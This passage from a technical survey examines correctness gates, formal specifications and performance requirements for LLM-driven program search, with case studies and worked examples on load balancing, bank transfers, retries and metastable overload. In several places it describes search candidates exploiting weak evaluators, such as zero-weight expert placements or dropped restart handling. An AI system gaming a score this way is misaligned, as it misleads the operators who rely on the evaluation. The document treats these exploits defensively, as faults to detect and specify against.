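Evolutionary search works by small improvements, but a pass/fail gate can't register them because it rejects a candidate with one wrong line just as it rejects one that is wrong throughout. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend smooth scoring functions and giving an invalid program a low score instead of zero, so that later candidates can reuse its good parts.

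They tested this by adding an automatic repair step to OpenEvolve. In transaction scheduling, repairing a program with a syntax error improved the final score by a factor of 1.1. In table reordering, one candidate hit the 600-second time limit, but its repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. A gate that only discarded failures would have lost both programs.

The ShinkaEvolve framework uses only correct programs as parents. OpenEvolve has no correctness gate, so a broken program stays out of the next round only if the evaluator gives it a low enough score. Cheng and colleagues credit OpenEvolve with the best result in nine of 20 combinations of task and model, and ShinkaEvolve with eight, but their table of average scores gives ten and four, counting a tie. By either count OpenEvolve did well without a gate, but the comparison can't isolate the gate's effect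 because the frameworks also choose parents and write prompts differently. The comparison is also based on scores, which a missing gate can raise by letting an invalid program win.

A graded penalty can guide the search and still keep invalid candidates below valid ones, but only if it is large enough. Suppose a candidate loses 10 points for each property it violates and gains one for each percentage point of speed. The forgetful voting scheme makes elections 40% faster and violates one property, so it scores 30. A correct design that is 15% faster scores 15, so the search will select the faulty design and build on it. If the penalty is larger than any possible speed gain, every valid candidate ranks above every invalid one, and the invalid ones are still ranked among themselves. The AIChilles experiment gave invalid candidates a flat score of −100, which did not rank them.

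Counting violations is a crude measure of how wrong a program is because it ignores severity. If a specification has ten properties, the forgetful scheme satisfies nine of them but still fails to do what an election is for. *Verilog-Evolve* (2026), which generates hardware designs, uses a score that depends on both the number and the severity of failures. Its evaluator finds failures by simulation, so the score covers only the simulated cases.

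The final program must pass every check, but the parents used to generate new candidates need not. A search can keep a few promising failures as parents, mark them as invalid, and choose its answer only from candidates that pass.

### Running the cheap checks first

Formal checks can be slow, and most early candidates aren't worth checking this way. Cheng and colleagues propose cascading evaluators, which start with a rough cost model and move on to more detailed simulators, then emulators and finally the real system. GEPA already uses a simple cascade by testing candidates on a small batch first.

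The same order suits formal tools. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for proofs about TLA+ specifications, gives LLM agents a fast check of syntax and meaning, model checkers for testing a conjecture on small cases, and a full proof checker. The agent's success depends only on the proof checker's result.

Suppose a search produces 100 candidates and each proof takes three hours. Proving all of them would take 300 hours. A one-second syntax check might leave 60 candidates, and a one-minute model check might reduce those to 20. A five-minute simulation of each could then pick the best two. Running these checks and proving only the final two would take just under nine hours in total.

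A cascade loses good candidates if an early stage rejects them by mistake. A counterexample from an accurate model is a safe reason to reject a candidate, because the candidate could not be proved correct anyway, but a good candidate can get a low score on a small, noisy sample. In the congestion-control task, where scores varied between runs of the same program, GEPA rejected 89% to 97% of proposals. Cheng and colleagues warn that this kind of filter can discard valid ones.

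Leaving the slow, full check until the end is also risky, because by then all the surviving candidates may descend from one program and share its fault. Running the full check occasionally during the search would catch this earlier, and the evaluator could turn each failure into a quick test for later rounds.

### Searches that already use formal checks

Many searches still rely on people for the last check. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, and a programmer reviews the best encryption code before it goes into the library. The paper describes automatically checking that this code is equivalent to the original as an unsolved research problem. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) accepts a candidate only if it passes formal certificate checks, but its search adjusts numbers in control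 programs whose structure is fixed.

Miao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IC3-Evolve*, used an LLM to rewrite and improve the code of a program that uses IC3, an algorithm for deciding whether a hardware design can reach a bad state. IC3's answers are unusually easy to check because they come with evidence. An "unsafe" answer comes with a run that reaches the bad state, which a simulator can replay. A "safe" answer comes with an invariant, a property that holds in every reachable state, and a separate tool can check that the invariant is valid and rules out the bad state.

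In each of 200 rounds, GPT-5-Codex changed selected parts of the program. The evaluator ran the new version on 100 public problems, with a limit of 30 minutes for each. It rejected any candidate with even one missing or invalid piece of evidence and compared the rest by average solving time, with a double penalty for timeouts. The table shows how many problems each program solved.

| Program | Problems used in the search (100) | New public problems (100) | Industrial problems (302) |
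|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75 | 75 | 187 |
| Original with a newer logic solver | 85 | 85 | 198 |
| rIC3, a recent competition winner, with the same newer solver | 86 | 89 | 182 |
| Evolved program | 92 | 94 | 225 |

The evolved program also uses the newer logic solver, so the second row is the fairer baseline. The gains are still substantial, and they carry over to problems that the search hadn't used. But on the industrial problems, the evolved program found fewer unsafe designs than the original (36 versus 39).

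The gate also rejected a change that the LLM proposed. The change would have solved nine more problems, enough to win on performance alone, but its evidence failed the independent check.

The gate checks the program's runs, not its code, so a faulty change could pass if it gave no wrong answer on the 100 problems. Miao and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they present the gate as a guarantee that the search can't make the program unsound. Users can guard against such faults by checking the evidence every time they run the program. They could do this with a load balancer, which can list its assignments, but most system code doesn't allow it. For example, one successful election can't show that two leaders will never appear.

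Compiler researchers check the code itself. Several groups have used Alive2 to decide whether to accept rewrites proposed by an LLM. Alive2 checks only a limited number of loop iterations, so it can miss errors that appear in later ones. It also can't settle every case. Ye and colleagues cite one such system, LLM-Vectorizer, as an example of limited ability to prove rewrites correct, reporting that Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of its test programs. Another system, which combined a bounded model checker with an LLM as judge, had a reported false-acceptance rate of 33.8%, too high for reliably screening out incorrect rewrites.

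*LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) offers a way around some of these limits. Lean is a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The paper's tool, Trivet, guides an LLM to write either a Lean proof that a rewrite is correct or a refutation showing that it is wrong. A refutation, unlike a failed proof attempt, gives the search a definite reason to drop a candidate. The researchers evaluated the tool on 148 LLVM transformations.

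Ye and colleagues also use Lean, but they let the agent replace whole algorithms. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and couldn't see the workloads used for timing. It found faster versions of 156 of 189 small functions and proved them equal to the originals. One original function found the longest increasing sequence in a list by trying every combination, which could take 2ⁿ branches for *n* numbers. The agent's version filled in a table instead, which took about *n*² steps and ran more than 4,000 times faster. To prove the two equal, the agent had to relate each entry in the table to the original recursive search.

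Most gains were much smaller. Half of the 189 functions sped up by less than 12% or not at all. Careless timing can produce differences of that size. In an earlier study that the paper cites, identical programs appeared to differ by 12% on average. Ye and colleagues therefore timed each pair nine times and alternated the order.

They then tried 17 larger applications. Agents translated the programs from C, C++, Go or Rust into Lean, then produced 92 faster functions with proofs. These functions made the Lean versions faster in 47 of 51 scenarios, by 12% on average across all 51. But Lean programs are slow, and even after optimisation they ran at about 15% of the original programs' speed. They beat the originals in only three scenarios.

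The proofs compare the new Lean code with the old Lean code, so only tests covered mistakes in the translation to Lean. Across all 40 programs that the agents translated, the Lean versions passed 88% of the tests that the originals had passed. The study also excludes concurrency and functions that read files or use the network, and it assumes that Lean's compiler preserves what the proofs establish.

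None of the proofs is about speed. Ye and colleagues describe how an agent could write a special version of a function for common inputs and keep the old one for the rest. The proof would guarantee the right answer on both paths, but it wouldn't prevent the overload described earlier, in which people come to rely on the fast path's extra capacity and the slow path can't keep up.

Equality is also the wrong requirement for many system tasks, because a better deadline policy has to make different choices from the old one, and a better transaction scheduler has to produce a different order. Ye and colleagues suggest replacing equality with a weaker relation between the old and new results, but they warn that a loose relation would let a rewrite drop behaviour that other code needs. Using a weaker relation therefore requires someone to define which differences are acceptable.

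*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) addresses distributed systems, where a property has to hold under every possible order of events. Several of these researchers also worked on the ADRS experiments. The ADRS team still considers protocols such as Paxos and Raft difficult because a change often affects several parts at once. The method in the 2026 paper builds the code and its proof together, learns from failed attempts and uses performance measurements in the same loop. The resulting systems are up to three times as fast as published verified ones, but this comparison doesn't show how they perform against fast systems without proofs. The method also needs a written specification for each system.

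## What a correctness specification has to state

A gate, a model checker or a proof can enforce only the requirements that someone has written down. *Some thoughts on good spec properties*, by Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches TLA+, illustrates such requirements with a model of bank transfers. Each transfer has three steps: it checks that the sender's balance covers the amount, adds the money to the recipient's account and subtracts it from the sender's. Several transfers can run at the same time.

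### The parts of a specification

A specification starts with the state, meaning the facts that can change, and the actions that are allowed to change them. In the bank, the state contains every balance and the step that each transfer has reached, and the actions are the three steps. How finely the author divides the actions matters, because if a whole transfer were one action, nothing could happen between its check and its withdrawal, and the model would miss a serious bug.

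The bug appears when an account holds $5 and two $4 transfers leave it at once. Both can pass the balance check before either subtracts its money, so the account ends at −$3, which violates the safety property that no balance is ever negative. Wayne compares that property with a narrower one, that the balance still covers any transfer that has passed its check but hasn't finished. The narrow property fails a little earlier in the same run, which makes the fault easier to trace. He still considers the broad one more important because it describes damage that people outside the system can see, and it covers every other action that might overdraw an account.

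A bank that refused every transfer would never overdraw an account, so the specification also needs a liveness property requiring that every requested transfer eventually completes unless the sender has too little money.

A specification also has to state its assumptions about faults and the environment. If the computer stops after the deposit and restarts without finishing the transfer, the recipient keeps money that the sender never paid. Whether the design is correct depends on whether the specification allows this. In *Assumptions weaken properties* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Computer Things, Wayne explains that every added assumption weakens a property, because the property guarantees nothing when the assumption is false. Some assumptions are unavoidable, since no sorting program can guarantee a result if somebody may switch off the computer. Others save money or make a check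 practical. But checking that an assumption holds is separate from checking the code and often needs a different tool. In a search, an unrealistic assumption becomes another gap in the evaluator. If the evaluator assumes that machines never stop, a candidate can gain speed by dropping the code that handles a restart.

Finally, the specification has to state what must stay unchanged. Transfers shouldn't create or destroy money, so the total across accounts must be the same whenever no transfer is under way. During a transfer the total is briefly higher, because the amount is in both accounts between the deposit and the withdrawal.

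The table-reordering task shows why this part needs exact wording. Cheng and colleagues allow the program to change the order of rows and fields, but not which ones the table includes. The evaluator that compared only row and character counts missed programs that left values under the wrong column names. An exact rule would require every original row to appear as often as before, with each value still under its own column name. Sometimes the format of the result is meant to change. In an example from Computer Things, an old function returns users' names and a new one returns their ID numbers, so the test looks up the names before comparing the results.

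### A specification for placing experts

The load balancer for mixture-of-experts models needs a simpler specification, because each call takes a list of loads and returns one placement. Suppose the program also decides how to divide each expert's tokens among its copies. Let *n*(*e*, *g*) be the number of copies of expert *e* on GPU *g*, a non-negative integer, and let *p*(*e*, *g*) be the share of that expert's tokens sent to GPU *g*. There are *E* experts and *G* GPUs with *K* slots each, and at least as many slots in total as experts.

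| Rule | Exact form |
|---|---|
| Coverage: every expert has a copy | *n*(*e*, 1) + … + *n*(*e*, *G*) ≥ 1 for every expert *e* |
| Total: the copies fill the available slots | All the *n*(*e*, *g*) add up to *GK* |
| Capacity: no GPU holds too many copies | *n*(1, *g*) + … + *n*(*E*, *g*) ≤ *K* for every GPU *g* |
| Traffic: all of an expert's tokens go to its own copies | *p*(*e*, *g*) ≥ 0, *p*(*e*, *g*) = 0 wherever *n*(*e*, *g*) = 0, and *p*(*e*, 1) + … + *p*(*e*, *G*) = 1 for every expert *e* |

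For example, experts A, B, C and D receive 40, 30, 20 and 10 tokens, and there are two GPUs with three slots each. GPU 1 holds A, B and C, and GPU 2 holds A and two copies of D. A program that gives B, C and D zero weight and splits A's tokens equally counts 20 tokens on each GPU, a perfect balance. This satisfies the coverage, total and capacity rules. It breaks only the traffic rule, because the shares for B, C and D each add up to zero. Once the tokens for B, C and D go to their experts, GPU 1 has 70 tokens and GPU 2 has 30. The balance, which Cheng and colleagues define as the average load divided by the highest, falls from 1 to 0.71.

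Other changes to the corrected placement break different rules:

| Change | Rules that reject it |
|---|---|
| Set the shares for B, C and D to zero | Traffic |
| Replace the only copy of C with another copy of A | Coverage and traffic |
| Remove one copy of D and leave its slot empty | Total |
| Move one copy of D to GPU 1 | Capacity |
| Swap the two GPUs' contents and traffic | None, because the placement is still correct |

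Cheng and colleagues closed the zero-weight loophole with the coverage rule. This rule is enough if the program decides only where the copies go, but a program that also divides the tokens could pass by keeping one idle copy of each expert. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of how LLM agents work on long tasks, describes a benchmark version in which the program returns only the placement. That version's written rules cover the first three lines of the specification and also require copies from the same group of experts to be on one node (a machine with several GPUs). They also state assumptions about the input, such as that the copies divide evenly among the GPUs.

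None of the four rules covers balance, which belongs in the score. The evaluator should calculate balance from the recorded tokens, not from weights that the candidate can set.

### When an assertion is enough

A few lines of ordinary code can check these rules after each call, so they don't need a formal language. Such a check is a runtime assertion, a condition the program tests while it runs. It would have caught the zero-weight exploit on the first workload. Operators could also leave it on in production and keep the old placement whenever a new one fails the check.

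An assertion, like any test, checks only the inputs that somebody runs. A formal check could cover, for example, all systems with up to eight experts and four GPUs. It could also cover every order of events, which matters more when several things happen at once.

Suppose the balancer moves expert C's only copy from GPU 1 to GPU 2 while the system is running. It loads C on GPU 2, updates the routing table and then overwrites the copy on GPU 1. Meanwhile, a sender looks up C in the table and then delivers tokens to the GPU listed there. The balancer's three steps and the sender's two can happen in ten orders. In two of them, the sender looks up C before the table changes and delivers the tokens after GPU 1 has overwritten C, so the tokens reach a GPU that no longer has C.

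An assertion on the balancer's output passes in all ten orders, because the old and new placements are both correct. An assertion on GPU 1 could catch the stray tokens, but only if a test runs one of the two bad orders. Neither bad order occurs if every delivery in the test finishes before the balancer takes its next step. A model checker tries all ten orders and returns a bad one as a counterexample.

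GPU 1 could avoid the fault by keeping C until all tokens sent under the old table have arrived. This repair relies on tokens always arriving. If the network can lose them, GPU 1 might wait forever, and the specification would need a liveness property to expose that.

### Weak, vacuous and over-strict specifications

*Some tests are stronger than others* (2023), another of Wayne's newsletters, calls one property stronger than another if every system that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, a test that 1 + 2 equals 3 is stronger than a test that the answer is greater than 1. A weaker test adds no evidence of correctness, but it can help to locate a fault. In the placement specification, the traffic rule is stronger than the coverage rule, since tokens for an expert without a copy have nowhere to go. If both rules fail, a copy is missing, but if only the traffic rule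 fails, the copies are there and the tokens aren't reaching them.

A specification is too weak if it accepts wrong behaviour. For example, if a sorting program only has to produce sorted output, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. A search that rewards speed would favour this program, because returning an empty list takes almost no time. The specification also has to require the output to be a permutation of the input, with the same items occurring the same number of times.

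A specification for a single function usually has a precondition, which states what inputs the function must handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of its result. A specification is vacuous if it rules out nothing. This can happen because every result satisfies the postcondition, or because no input can meet the precondition and so the postcondition never applies.

An over-strict specification rejects correct behaviour, such as a better placement that differs from the original program's, and an over-forgiving one accepts incorrect behaviour. Federico Mora described both problems in a talk on systems that generate programs with machine learning and check them symbolically. Chechik, Kang and colleagues summarise the talk in *Specification Engineering*, the report of a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. An over-strict specification can be harder to notice than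 an over-forgiving one, because the search discards the good candidates and reports only the best of what remains.

One specification can contain both mistakes. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM's specification for a function that swaps upper and lower case and returns other characters unchanged. The postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter produce some capital letter, so turning "b" into "Q" would pass. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly. A verifier accepted this specification because the real code satisfies it.

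### Wayne's criticism of AI-written specifications

Wayne argues in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026) that AI-written specifications often check almost nothing. About 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contain the word "Claude", which suggests to him that many beginners are using AI to write specifications.

His main example is a project with a specification in Alloy, another formal modelling language. The specification allows an import if the data is signed or the policy permits unsigned data. It then checks that an import isn't allowed when neither condition holds, and that signed data can be imported. Both statements follow directly from the definition, so the check can only detect a mistake in writing the definition. The file didn't compile, so the project's developer can't have run it. The project's TLA+ specification has the same weakness. One action detects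 a threat and sets the decision to "block", and the property requires that decision for a detected threat.

Wayne calls these obvious properties. Checking them can catch a missing condition or a forgotten variable update, but he thinks the real value of formal methods is in checking subtle properties, which fail because of concurrency or because one bad step has consequences several steps later. For the import rule, a subtler property would be that the system never uses unsigned data after the policy has banned it. This could fail if the policy changed between the check and the import.

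Wayne does give a counterexample, in which Cheng Huang used AI to write a TLA+ specification with the property that a read never returns an older version of the data than any earlier commit. But Huang already had a complete specification of the system in another language, and he may have the expertise to get more from an LLM than most developers could. Even with explicit instructions, Wayne and a client could not get Claude to write either a good liveness property or a good property about how the state may change from one step to the next.

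This is the experience of one specialist, Wayne, who says he sees the problem in almost every AI-written specification but doesn't count the cases. He also warned that his article might be out of date within months. Still, his examples show that a successful check means little until someone has asked which faults would make it fail.

### Testing a specification

One way to answer that question is to test the specification on examples. It should accept behaviour known to be correct and reject the same behaviour once a fault is added, as the placement rules rejected the altered placements.

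*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) automated this for Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Many Dafny specifications make statements about all possible values, which a program can't simply run. Lahiri's tool therefore replaces the body of a function with one fixed input and output, then uses the verifier to check whether the specification holds. It does this first with correct outputs and then with up to five altered outputs for each. The completeness score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

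One of the functions finds the elements that two lists have in common. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the answer is 4 and 5. GPT-4's specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and banned duplicates, but it did not require the result to contain all the shared elements. It therefore also accepted a result containing only 4. Human reviewers had rated the specification as strong, but it scored 0.6.

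Lahiri's tool could check 64 of 153 specifications, and its scores mostly agreed with the human labels. It also exposed mistakes in the tests, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25. A weakness of the method is that it counts every failed proof as a rejection, even if the verifier stopped without reaching a result.

Misu and colleagues remove that ambiguity in Spec-Harness, a tool for Java specifications. For each example, the verifier tries to prove that the specification accepts it and, separately, that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the example doesn't count. The tool also tests preconditions, which should accept valid inputs and reject those on which the function fails. It reports four scores, so a low one indicates which part is wrong and whether it is too weak or too strict.

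The correct outputs come from running a reference program, usually on five inputs per function. The inputs, chosen to exercise as much of the code as possible, covered about 98% of its branches on average.

They then scored 14,934 specifications, most of them written by LLMs, that a verifier had already accepted. The specifications were for functions from two collections with 782 tasks in total. Of the specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition, and about another 3% came with code that the LLM had changed. Only 35.6% accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the altered ones.

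Houdini, an older tool that builds specifications from templates, ranked first by verifier acceptance, at 94% and 67% on the two collections, but almost none of its specifications passed the combined test. It starts with many possible conditions and removes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory preconditions remain. In about 91% of its accepted specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

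The scores are approximate. Two doctoral students rated 100 of the specifications, and the combined test agreed with their overall judgement on 67. An earlier measure, which changes the code and counts how often verification then fails, tracked their completeness ratings more closely on the 55 specifications it could be applied to. But it gives a single number, and only 27% of its detections came from the changed code failing a postcondition. Most of the others were timeouts or unrelated verification failures.

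Misu and colleagues also gave the four scores to coding agents as feedback. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Codex and the researchers' own agent, VeriAct, ran on GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had ten tool calls per task, and the final test used examples the agent hadn't seen. The table gives the percentage of 120 tasks in each collection whose specification verified and passed the combined test. The figure in brackets is the percentage whose specification verified, whether or not it passed that test.

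| Collection and agent | Verifier only | With Spec-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGenBench, Claude Code | 52% (86%) | 62% (74%) |
| SpecGenBench, Codex | 60% (88%) | 75% (88%) |
| SpecGenBench, VeriAct | 57% (90%) | 63% (88%) |
| FormalBench, Claude Code | 23% (68%) | 28% (45%) |
| FormalBench, Codex | 25% (74%) | 41% (69%) |
| FormalBench, VeriAct | 25% (87%) | 28% (68%) |

The gains were statistically significant for Codex on both collections and for Claude Code on SpecGenBench. In most cases fewer specifications passed verification, partly because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove within ten calls. The results without feedback suggest that newer models still often wrote weak specifications, though short Java functions don't test Wayne's point about concurrency.

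Spec-Harness checks the returned value but not what else must stay unchanged. It also assumes the reference program is correct, so a bug there would become part of the test. Its method needs care when several answers are acceptable. For example, swapping the contents of two identical GPUs changes a placement without making it wrong, so a specification that rejected the swap would be too strict.

Examples can show that a specification disagrees with a known answer, but people still have to decide whether it describes what they want. The Dagstuhl participants didn't agree on what counts as a specification and instead listed desirable properties, including precision, readability, ease of modification and fitness for the intended use. According to Chechik and colleagues, the working group on quality concluded that the field has no shared definitions of these qualities. The group described validation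 as making sure that a formal model matches the real world or people's ideas, and noted that universities rarely teach validation.

Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed reported an experiment in which people and AI agents worked on designing search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents but often settled details too early or lost the context, and he called the results "specifictions". Pamela Zave of Princeton presented a formal model of network architecture in which 62% of the code is there only to validate the model, which shows how much work validation can take.

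## Specifying speed, overload and worst cases

The specifications for elections, bank transfers and expert placement do not specify timing. Even the liveness property for transfers requires only that each one eventually completes, so transfers that each took a year would satisfy it. The AI searches, however, mostly optimise speed or cost. Cheng and colleagues found that more than a third of the papers at five leading systems, networking and database conferences have a performance algorithm as their main contribution. An ADRS evaluator with an added formal correctness check would still not check a candidate's speed on any workload outside the scoring set.

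A guarantee about the slow path is a performance property, so the model behind it has to include time, queues or costs.

### Four kinds of performance requirement

In the table, *T*(*x*) is the time a program takes on input *x*, and *X* is the set of inputs it has to handle.

| Requirement | Exact form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for every allowed input | *T*(*x*) ≤ *B* for every *x* in *X* | Every read needs at most 20 ms of processing |
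| Bound on a percentile | If inputs follow distribution *D*, *T*(*x*) ≤ *B* with probability at least *q* | With last month's mix of requests, 99% of reads need at most 1 ms |
| Maximum gap from a reference algorithm | *V*(*x*) ≥ (1 − *g*)*V*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*, where *V* is the value achieved and *V*\* is the reference's value | A router always carries at least 90% of the traffic that the best possible plan would carry |
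| Recovery | After any disturbance up to a stated size and length, performance returns to its target within time *R* and stays there until the next disturbance | Thirty seconds after a short outage, 99% of new requests get a timely reply |

Choosing a percentile bound or a bound on every read changes which candidates pass. The tuned worker in the earlier example handled 99% of requests in 0.5 ms and the rest in 25 ms. It meets the percentile bound in the table but breaks the bound that requires every read to finish within 20 ms. Neither bound would reveal the danger of responding to the worker's higher speed by sending it more traffic, so the specification also needs a recovery requirement to catch that.

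A bound can hold for every input only if the inputs are limited or the bound grows with their size. For example, requiring memory use to grow no faster than the number of transactions would have excluded the evolved scheduler whose memory use grew with the square of that number.

Measuring the gap from a reference is useful when no fixed target is fair. In the deadline job, no policy can save money if spot machines never become available, so no minimum saving can be guaranteed. The best plan in hindsight uses information that no real policy has, namely when every spot machine will disappear, so an existing policy such as Uniform Progress may be a fairer reference.

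All four can serve as constraints in the search.

### How retries keep an overload going

In a metastable failure, an overload sustains itself after its trigger has ended. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework for these failures, based on cases at Facebook. Charapko worked on both this paper and the larger study that followed.

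*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. The researchers attribute at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the preceding decade to such failures. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common. Retries, in which clients resend unanswered requests, sustained more than half of the failures. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement, and they marked some cases as only plausible.

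A small calculation shows how retries do this. Suppose a server can process 1,000 requests a second and receives 600. A client that gets no reply within one second resends its request once, and gives up after another second without a reply. The server processes requests in the order they arrive, even if the client has stopped waiting.

If the server pauses for half a second, 300 requests build up. All of them get a reply in time, and the backlog clears in less than a second.

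If the pause lasts two seconds, 1,200 original requests and 600 retries build up. A new request then waits 1.8 seconds, so its client sends it again. Demand is therefore 1,200 requests a second, 200 more than the server can process, and the backlog keeps growing after the pause ends. A minute later, new requests face a wait of almost 14 seconds, and the server is constantly busy sending replies to clients that have given up.

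With a load of 450 requests a second, the same two-second pause leaves 1,350 requests waiting. Retries raise demand to 900 a second, which is still below the server's capacity, so the backlog shrinks. After 3.5 seconds the wait falls below one second and new requests stop timing out. The backlog is gone about six seconds after the pause ends.

One retry can at most double the load. Below 500 original requests a second, demand therefore stays under 1,000, and retries alone can't keep the overload going. Huang and colleagues prove a general version:

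*C*<sub>stable</sub> = *C* / (*w*<sub>L</sub> × *w*<sub>C</sub>)

*C* is the normal capacity, *w*<sub>L</sub> is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and *w*<sub>C</sub> is the largest factor by which the feedback can divide the capacity. A system whose normal load is below *C*<sub>stable</sub> always recovers once the trigger ends. In the example, *C*<sub>stable</sub> is 1,000 / (2 × 1) = 500. With two retries, *C*<sub>stable</sub> would be 333, and with unlimited retries no load would be safe.

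The factor *w*<sub>C</sub> matters because an overload can also slow the server down. In a load test at Twitter, long queues left less free memory, so the system spent more time on garbage collection, which reclaims unused memory. That slowed processing and made the queues even longer. If such an effect halved the capacity in the retry example, the safe load would fall to 250.

Above the threshold, a system is vulnerable but may still recover, as it did after the half-second pause. Whether it recovers depends on how severe the trigger is, how long it lasts and how close the normal load is to capacity.

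Staying below the threshold costs money. To serve 6,000 requests a second, an operator needs ten servers at 600 each, but 13 to keep each one below 500. An evaluator that scores cost under normal load will give ten servers the better score. Huang and colleagues say that operators run systems in the vulnerable state all the time because it is more efficient. For example, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 with a cache that answers 90% of them, until the cache fails. In the summary of the talk *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko (2024) calls it naive to rely on avoiding the vulnerable state, which is sometimes impossible.

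### Turning recovery into a property

An operator can use a recovery requirement to allow high load while forbidding permanent failure. In the retry example, the requirement could be that if clients send at most 600 original requests a second and the server pauses for at most two seconds, then from 30 seconds after the pause until the next pause, at least 99% of new requests get a reply within one second.

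The original design breaks this requirement, and the two-second pause is the counterexample. Adding servers would fix it, but so would several cheaper changes. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that the usual response of cutting the load misses the real problem, scheduling. In their model of a retry storm, clients retry at fixed intervals, and making them wait longer before each successive retry removes the failure but adds delay. The researchers prefer to have the server handle original requests before retries. In the example, the server would then receive 600 priority requests a second, and its backlog of originals could shrink by 400 a second. New requests would start getting timely replies half a second after the pause.

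The calculation assumes steady traffic, a single server and requests that all take the same amount of work. Real traffic comes in bursts, so a load that averages 480 will sometimes exceed 500. Retries can also multiply across layers. If a client and an intermediate service each retry once, one request can become four, and the threshold falls to 250.

A recovery property also has to use the right measurement. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept oscillating. They say such failures may not show up as high latency or low throughput, so a requirement about reply times alone could miss them.

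The researchers redesigned the platform's cluster manager, which controls how many servers are active, and proved that it recovers from a defined set of shocks. The proof covers every fault that those shocks can trigger, so nobody has to find the original fault first. It doesn't cover other shocks, and the researchers expect new types of shock to expose new weaknesses, as happens in security.

### Predicting an overload before it happens

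The formula for *C*<sub>stable</sub> shows which loads are safe from any trigger, but not how large a surge a vulnerable system can survive. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a series of tools developed partly at AWS. An engineer describes the system's queues, threads, timeouts and retries once, and several tools use that description.

Their example is a server that can process ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients time out after five seconds and retry up to five times. By the formula, any load above about 1.7 requests a second is vulnerable.

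The most abstract tool is a Markov chain, a model that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here the state is the number of requests in the queue and the number waiting for a retry. The model has a tipping point at about 40 requests in the queue and 30 waiting for a retry, beyond which the system tends to drift towards a full queue and stay there. The model can also estimate the average time to recover from a full queue.

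The researchers then simulated a surge, with five requests a second for five minutes, 15 for ten minutes and five again for the last half hour. Response times never recovered with a queue limit of 150, but they did with a limit of 35. This is probably because the server needs 15 seconds to work through 150 requests, three times as long as clients wait, but only 3.5 seconds to work through 35.

At the normal load the queue would almost never reach 35, so an ordinary benchmark would give both settings nearly the same score. A search would not favour the safe setting unless its evaluator also included the surge.

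The researchers reproduced the failure in an emulator, which runs on real cloud infrastructure but replaces the service's own work with a timed wait. The results were broadly similar to the simulation's, but the proportion of retries after the surge was 20% higher, and they were still looking for the reason.

The Markov chain is the roughest of these tools. It assumes arrivals and processing times follow one standard random pattern and replaces individual timers and retry counts with probabilities. Isaacs and colleagues say these approximations get worse as retries multiply the work, so the model is least accurate in the conditions it is meant to study. They use it to find suspicious settings, which they then confirm with the other tools.

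### Searching for the worst input

Queue limits and timeouts are single numbers, so an engineer can try many values of each. But the worst input for a routing program may be a particular combination of hundreds of traffic demands, which random testing is unlikely to produce.

MetaOpt uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of mathematical constraints, to search for inputs on which a heuristic performs far worse than the optimal solution. A heuristic is a fast method that doesn't always find the best answer. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) explains that MetaOpt takes a model of the heuristic and a model of the optimal solution.

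One of its targets was a method that Microsoft uses to route traffic between datacenters. The method sends every small demand along its shortest path and then finds the best routes for the rest. Suppose the links from A to B and from B to C can each carry 100 units, and a longer route from A to C can carry 50. The demands are 100 units from A to B, 100 from B to C and 50 from A to C. If the method counts 50 as small, it sends that demand through B. This leaves room for only 50 units of each larger demand, so the network carries 150 units. The best plan sends the small demand along the longer route and carries all 250.

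A solver treats the three demands as unknowns and searches for the values that maximise the gap. If it finishes, it has proved that no allowed demands produce a larger gap in the model. If it stops early, there may be a worse case than the one it found.

Congestion control, which decides how fast a sender puts data into a network, must be modelled over time. CCAC, a verification tool that Venkat Arun and colleagues published in 2021, allows the modelled network to behave in any way within stated limits. A solver searches these behaviours for a sequence of delays that makes an algorithm violate a performance property, such as using at least half of the link's capacity.

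Suppose a link can carry 100 packets per round trip, and a sender halves its rate whenever a round trip takes more than 60 ms. A trip normally takes 50 ms, but delays unrelated to congestion can add as much as 15 ms. If these delays exceed 10 ms on every trip, the rate falls from 100 packets per trip to 50, then to 25, and so on. Over ten trips the sender uses 20% of the link's capacity, although the link is never congested.

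If a simulator adds a long delay to one trip in ten at random, it will produce the necessary nine long delays in a row about once in a billion runs. A solver can find the sequence directly because it chooses the delays. The one-in-a-billion figure holds only if the delays are independent, but real delays often cluster. Someone still has to decide whether such a sequence is realistic enough for the requirement to cover it.

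### Giving the worst cases to a language model

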